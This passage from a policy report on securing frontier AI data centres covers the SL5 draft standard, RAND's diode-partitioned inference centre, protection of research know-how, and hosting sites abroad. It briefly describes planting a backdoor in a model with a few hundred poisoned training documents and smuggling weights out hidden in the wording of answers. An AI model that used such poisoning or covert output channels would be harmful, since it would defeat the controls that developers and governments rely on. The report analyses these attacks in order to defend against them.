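Developers cannot buy AI chips that meet the requirements of these designs. The chip would have to block the server's main processor from accessing the chip's memory, even if an intruder controlled that processor. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this isolation depends on the main processor's protected mode, which interposer attacks have already defeated. The chip would also have to prevent an intruder from leaking data by chaining individually harmless operations.

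Staff would fill in a private version of the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The top two levels of vetting would add interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Only people at the highest level could enter a protected area without an escort, and two of them would have to be there at all times. Keeping one such area staffed day and night would take at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, not allowing for holidays.

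The draft is weakest on data from outside. Training text has to be brought in, so an air gap does not stop poisoned documents that staff carry in with it. The draft requires staff to hold all incoming data in a separate area, scan it automatically and review whatever the scanner quarantines. But it also states that the best available scanners are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so a scanner that catches nearly all such documents might still let through enough to plant one.

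### RAND's secure inference data centre

In August 2026 RAND proposed a secure inference data centre that only runs trained models to answer users' questions. The design leaves out every feature this job does not need and divides the rest into strictly separated partitions. One-way links, called data diodes, carry information between the partitions.

A simple data diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other. A stolen password or a changed setting cannot reverse the flow of data, whereas an intruder who controls a firewall can reconfigure it to let traffic through. But the receiver cannot confirm that a message arrived, so the sender has to repeat messages or add extra data for correcting errors.

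Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, take the idea further and describe a terminal that runs the model itself and receives data over a one-way broadcast, with no path back to any outside network. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design, so they have an interest in its success. The design suits a user sitting at the terminal, but a data centre with distant users also needs a way to send answers out.

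The following example of how these parts could work together is simplified, and RAND's own layout may divide the tasks differently. Suppose an emergency planner asks a model which hospitals to evacuate first.

1. The question arrives in an outer partition, which checks the planner's identity and holds no weights. Software there converts the question into a fixed format, such as plain text of limited length.
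2. An inbound diode carries it to a small program that rejects anything in the wrong format.
3. The model, in an inner partition, writes an answer. Its software is fixed, and no outside administrator can log in, because no connection exists for that purpose.
4. A second small program checks the answer's format and length, and an outbound diode carries it to the outer partition.
5. The outer partition sends the answer to the planner.

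RAND wants the rules for passing data between partitions to be formally verified. Engineers write down exactly what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. Such proofs take a lot of work and are practical mainly for small programs, which is another reason to remove features. They also depend on the engineers having written the right rule. If the rule allows any text under a certain length, for example, a program can obey it and still pass on an answer with pieces of the weights hidden in its wording.

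The diodes don't solve that problem either. An intruder who had sabotaged the model's software before installation could send it instructions in a question over the inbound link and receive stolen data in the answer over the outbound one. But the design does force the thief to use one narrow, monitored route. A cap on output and random checks of the answers, like those that Rinberg and colleagues tested, would still be worth having.

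RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most customers. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had reached similar conclusions in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Their slides describe a special-purpose site with few people, no networking, and a service that may be slow or intermittent. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This is plausible, because every remaining feature must be defended, but the slides give no test results.

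RAND says that such a centre could be built today with proven technologies. This seems true of the separate parts, since data diodes and formally verified software both exist. But RAND also urges others to begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim does not rest on a working example. The claim may also seem to conflict with the judgement in the SL5 draft that today's chips fall short. The two may be compatible, because a sealed site can rely more on the barriers around the chips and less on the chips' own defences.

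### Why a finished model is easier to isolate

A finished model doesn't change, so its operators can load it once, keep the software around it fixed and prove properties of the small programs at the boundary. During training, however, researchers constantly change their code, bring in new data and inspect the model when something goes wrong, so the data centre needs a way to let code and data in and measurements out.

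A single server can run a fairly large model, but frontier training needs thousands of chips working together. Some companies spread training over several sites to get enough electricity, and attackers can target the links between those sites. The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves, which may make multi-site training impossible. The Task Force offers a speculative alternative in which sites train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

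The Task Force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), wrote in *Security* that whether a developer could continue to run models for users at SL5 was an unsolved problem. RAND says it could, for a small number of users who can tolerate the restrictions. The developer would still need somewhere to train the model, and sealing the inference site achieves little if a state steals the weights from the training site.

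### Protecting what researchers know

A developer could keep its model weights safe and still lose the methods used to produce them. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's scale to research know-how, with five "insight security levels" matched to the same five classes of attacker. They identified 44 ways know-how can leak. The experts they consulted considered human methods, such as spying through recruited or careless staff, highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee might unintentionally reveal an important technique at a conference.

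The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people, documents or machines hold a whole idea. The first two levels need little more than ordinary good practice. The third adds formal document classification, segmented networks and an insider-threat programme. At the top two levels, developers may have to use isolated and shielded facilities, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

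These restrictions on know-how would be harder on researchers than the ones that protect weights. A company can lock away its weights and let most staff work elsewhere, but it cannot separate staff from what they know. Research also progresses through conversation, so a rule that keeps an idea from a spy may also keep it from a colleague who would have improved it. RAND does not specify which ideas developers should protect this way. It suggests that a company might reasonably choose level four for its weights and level two for its know-how if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

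This is a reason to send a finished model to a data centre abroad without the people and code that produced it. Someone who has the model's weights may still be able to work out some of the techniques used to make them.

### Where today's facilities stand

No developer or cloud provider publishes an independently checked security level. Thiergart's is the only public estimate in this table that uses RAND's scale directly, and the other levels are inferred from other evidence.

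| Subject | Evidence from | Likely level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most leading developers | May 2025 | Finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; perhaps a few starting on SL4 | Thiergart's own impression |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Below SL4, and not all of SL3 | The attackers and insiders that its standard excludes |
| A Microsoft site in the UAE | October 2024 | Visible controls typical of SL1 or SL2 | The CSIS researchers' tour |
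| Advanced US data centres | 2025 | Probably below SL4 | Gladstone AI's conclusion that China could spy on them |

Thiergart was well placed to judge because her work put her in contact with developers' security staff, but she was also arguing for more spending on security. She said that some leading developers were at a much lower level. Her estimate is also old for such a fast-moving industry. The evidence on Anthropic is more recent and comes from the company itself, which had little reason to understate its security. Anthropic falls short of SL3 because it excludes some insiders from the threats its security is meant to stop.

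The UAE entry is the least certain, because visitors cannot see most controls and Microsoft may have since improved the site. But nothing in the table suggests that any commercial data centre can resist a state that specifically targets it. In 2024, RAND warned that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than developers then seemed likely to make.

### Cost, chips and help from the state

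The SL5 draft gives no cost estimate, and neither does RAND's summary of its inference centre. Governments are used to paying for shielding and guards, though not on the scale of a large AI campus. Lost time may be a bigger problem than the expense. Thiergart thinks that the extreme secrecy of classified US programmes would make AI companies prohibitively slow, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote desert site. The SL5 draft tries to reduce these problems by letting staff work from protected offices and by keeping experiments outside the enclaves.

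A developer that falls behind its rivals while building such a secure data centre may decide that the security was not worth the delay. Thiergart therefore suggests that governments reward developers that build them, for instance with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Exemptions could speed up construction, but governments would have to choose them carefully because these sites contain so much power and cooling equipment.

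Dependence on chip makers is harder to solve with money. The draft calls for several suppliers of critical parts "where feasible". That is easy enough for encryption devices, but AI developers have few alternatives to Nvidia. Ascend-CC, one research design the Task Force considers promising, was developed for Huawei's Ascend chips, which American developers are unlikely to use. Other chip makers could adopt the idea, but they would have to do so years before the 2028 or 2029 target, for customers who have not yet committed to SL5.

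Other parts are more ordinary but may come from a rival state. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage operators from buying Chinese components. One tool it suggests is the validated end user programme, which the government has since apparently abandoned for data centres.

Both the SL5 Task Force and the RAND researchers who studied know-how think developers may need the state's help. Private companies cannot search intelligence files when vetting engineers, and the best US encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. But according to Thiergart, official clearances take too long for the AI industry, and many of its technical staff are not US citizens. She wants a new kind of vetting that would let trustworthy foreigners stay. Without it, a developer might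 have to lower its security level or lose some of its best researchers.

The draft's approval process is also surprisingly weak. A government would normally approve an intelligence facility, but the draft leaves approval to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The Task Force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides little, because the approver works for the company that needs the approval. RAND's scale requires an outside review as early as SL2.

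### What governments have done

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later NIST released a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which analyses threats to the computers, storage and networks in such a site. It recommends, among other measures, recording users' questions and the model's answers, using confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve critical steps such as putting a new model into service.

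The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says Guo and Tomlinson's draft implements the Action Plan's call. This overstates what the draft does, since they present it as a foundation for later guidelines. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. The SL5 draft is most demanding in these areas, which are also where a site abroad differs most from one at home. The guidance would be voluntary for companies.

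NIST (2026) also invited the SL5 Task Force to present its standard at a workshop on 22 and 23 July. Another Task Force talk covered "AI705", which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the original rules, gave opening remarks. RAND presented a separate standard for SL3, and an official from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation described a framework for a future government standard. NIST organised the event with a Defense Department programme for high-performance computing, so the relevant agencies have at least heard the proposals.

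No government is publicly known to have funded or tested a building based on RAND's study of inference centres or the SL5 draft, though an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep such a project secret. RAND paid for its study from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and in August it was still urging others to start prototyping. The SL5 draft invites government agencies to collaborate but names none that has agreed to apply it.

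The US government also has to decide who would be in charge. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. A separate RAND study sets out several ways to check developers' security. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers or approve companies for federal work, or an industry group could certify its members. An industry group might be quicker to set up but would be less independent.

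### Whether either design would work abroad

The United States already has rooms for handling secret intelligence in other countries, mostly in embassies, which the host government may not enter without permission. A commercial data centre has no such protection, so police with a warrant can enter even if it has a double-door security entrance. The operator could erase the encryption keys when the police arrived, but doing so might break local law.

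The SL5 standard would be especially hard to meet abroad. The Task Force has not worked out how to vet staff who are not US citizens or how to treat international offices. It doubts whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit all the monitoring it wants, and some other countries have stricter laws. If a local partner owns the building, as G42 does at Microsoft's sites, its guards and electricians would need the highest level of vetting or a constant escort, which would leave the partner with little control over its own property.

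RAND's inference centre would be a better fit. It needs few people on site, so a foreign intelligence service would have fewer to bribe, and it would hold a finished model rather than a research programme. It also tolerates delay, which would help if somebody cut a cable. But restricting physical access gives little protection if the host government controls the guards. That government may also object to a sealed building it cannot inspect, particularly if its own ministries send queries to the model there.

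In the NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson suggest designing data centres to produce continuous evidence of their security, partly to build trust with "exporters". This could make a foreign site easier to check. It would suit a centre with fixed software, because any change would be a warning sign. The evidence could leave through its own data diode, so the home government could watch the site without gaining a way in. The government would still need someone it trusted on site to confirm that the sensors were measuring the right building.
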